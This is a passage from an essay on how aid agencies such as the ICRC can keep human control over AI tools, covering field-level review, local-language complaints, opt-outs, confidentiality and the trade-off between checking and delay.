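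These figures come from storms in a rich country where inspectors could visit the buildings. Shelling damages houses differently from storms, and in a besieged town nobody may be able to collect the data needed to calculate recall. Aid agencies face a similar problem when forecasting hunger. According to a review cited by Ali and colleagues, the lack of reliable data from conflict areas is a barrier to assessing food insecurity.

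### How control differs from the military version

Unlike an army using targeting software, an aid agency can ask the people it serves whether its software is fair, and it often has to, because they know things its staff do not. For this to amount to control, they need to know that software influenced a decision and understand the reason for it. They also need to reach someone who can change the decision quickly, since a family that is hungry today cannot wait six months for an answer to a complaint.

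The language of the complaint procedure matters just as much. One Sudanese interviewee explained that many people in the north-west, near the border with Chad, hardly understand Arabic. An Arabic telephone line would give them no say. Agencies also have to hear from people other than the village leader, who may have left a rival's relatives off the list.

The ICRC's policy lets people opt out of an AI system as long as they do not lose comparable opportunities by doing so. This condition is essential because hungry people have no real choice about a face scan if refusing it means they get no flour. A worker with a paper register gives them a real choice. The Sudan study also describes paper as a safeguard where digital collection could endanger people or damage their trust.

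Confidentiality is another difference between military and humanitarian uses of AI. The US military can run chatbots on classified networks, but the ICRC gains access to prisoners and front lines because all sides trust it to keep what it learns private. Its staff may not upload confidential material to outside commercial AI services, even if one would translate a prisoner's letter better than any approved tool. Removing the prisoner's name may not make the letter safe to upload, because a language model can sometimes infer where a person lives from other details. Keeping control can therefore mean accepting a slower or less accurate result.

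Delay, however, can also kill. In the weapons debate, pausing before an attack usually protects civilians, but pausing a water delivery may harm them. Suppose software proposes 100 households for emergency water. Let *e* be the share of its decisions that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that a check would correct. If *H* is the average harm from an error and *W* the average harm to a household from waiting, a check before delivery is worth the delay when

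$$e \times d \times H > W$$

If 10% of the decisions are wrong and a local volunteer would correct 80% of those errors, the check prevents eight errors per 100 households. The check is worth waiting for if an error does more than 12.5 times as much harm as the delay does to one household. If a distant analyst would correct only 20% of the errors, the check prevents two per 100 households, and an error would have to do more than 50 times as much harm as the delay.

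In practice nobody can measure *H* and *W* precisely, but rough estimates are often enough to decide whether to act before checking. In extreme heat, the agency should send water to the proposed households at once and check the list while the lorries are moving. It would also need to reserve some supplies for households left off the first list. Someone should speak to a family before removing it from a food programme for months, because removal does great harm and a day's delay does little.

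### A check far from the field

The low catch rate in the second calculation underlies an important criticism of human oversight in aid work. An officer in Geneva or Nairobi can read a report on a town in Darfur and confirm that it is clear, complete and consistent, but cannot tell whether the well still works. Several volunteers in Sudan objected that AI did not know the actual situation, and a reviewer who knows only what is in the report has the same weakness. The organisation can then truthfully say that a human approved the decision, although nobody from the town influenced it.

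Distance can also keep reviewers from noticing bias. Ali and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model rated the urgency of the same simulated crisis very differently depending on the language of the description. A reviewer who receives only the English translation and the final score cannot tell that the original language affected the score.

Bringing control closer to the field is difficult where there is no internet connection. The Movement has more than 200,000 local branches, and many of them lack even basic technology, according to a page on the draft resolution from GDPC, a Red Cross centre for disaster preparedness. If headquarters buys the software, writes the instructions and holds the only account that can change a list, staff with better internet access will make the decisions by default.

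Defenders of these tools reply that small teams need them. A volunteer who cooks for 300 people in the morning cannot spend the evening writing a funding proposal in good English, and without the proposal the kitchen may have no money. Requiring full review of every text would favour large international agencies, which have many reviewers. Some local teams manage without AI (in one interviewee's room, a colleague handled all the data), but others have nobody to spare.

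The reply is convincing for translation, formatting and first drafts, since the volunteer already knows what the text should say. It does not justify letting AI decide what a neighbourhood needs. Even for drafts, the savings may be smaller than they look. Devidal notes that organisations also have to account for the cost of experts, training and safety checks, and for dependence on a supplier. Larger agencies and donors could cover these costs, so that a local group does not have to choose between paying for a subscription and buying food.

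The volunteer and the distant officer can divide the checking according to what each knows. The officer can verify the sums, the dates and whether evidence supports each claim. The volunteer should approve the description of what happened and what people need, in a language the volunteer speaks. When the connection is poor, a colleague can send the main points in a short voice message and wait for the volunteer to confirm or correct them. The volunteer also needs the authority to stop the officer from sending the report, because otherwise the volunteer is only being consulted.

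Suppose that software mistakes a baker and her cousin of the same name for one person and removes the baker's household from Thursday's food list. The officer sees what looks like a corrected duplicate. A volunteer who reads the names aloud at the distribution point on Wednesday will quickly learn that the two women have separate households. But the baker will get her food on Thursday only if the volunteer can put her back on the list without waiting for headquarters.
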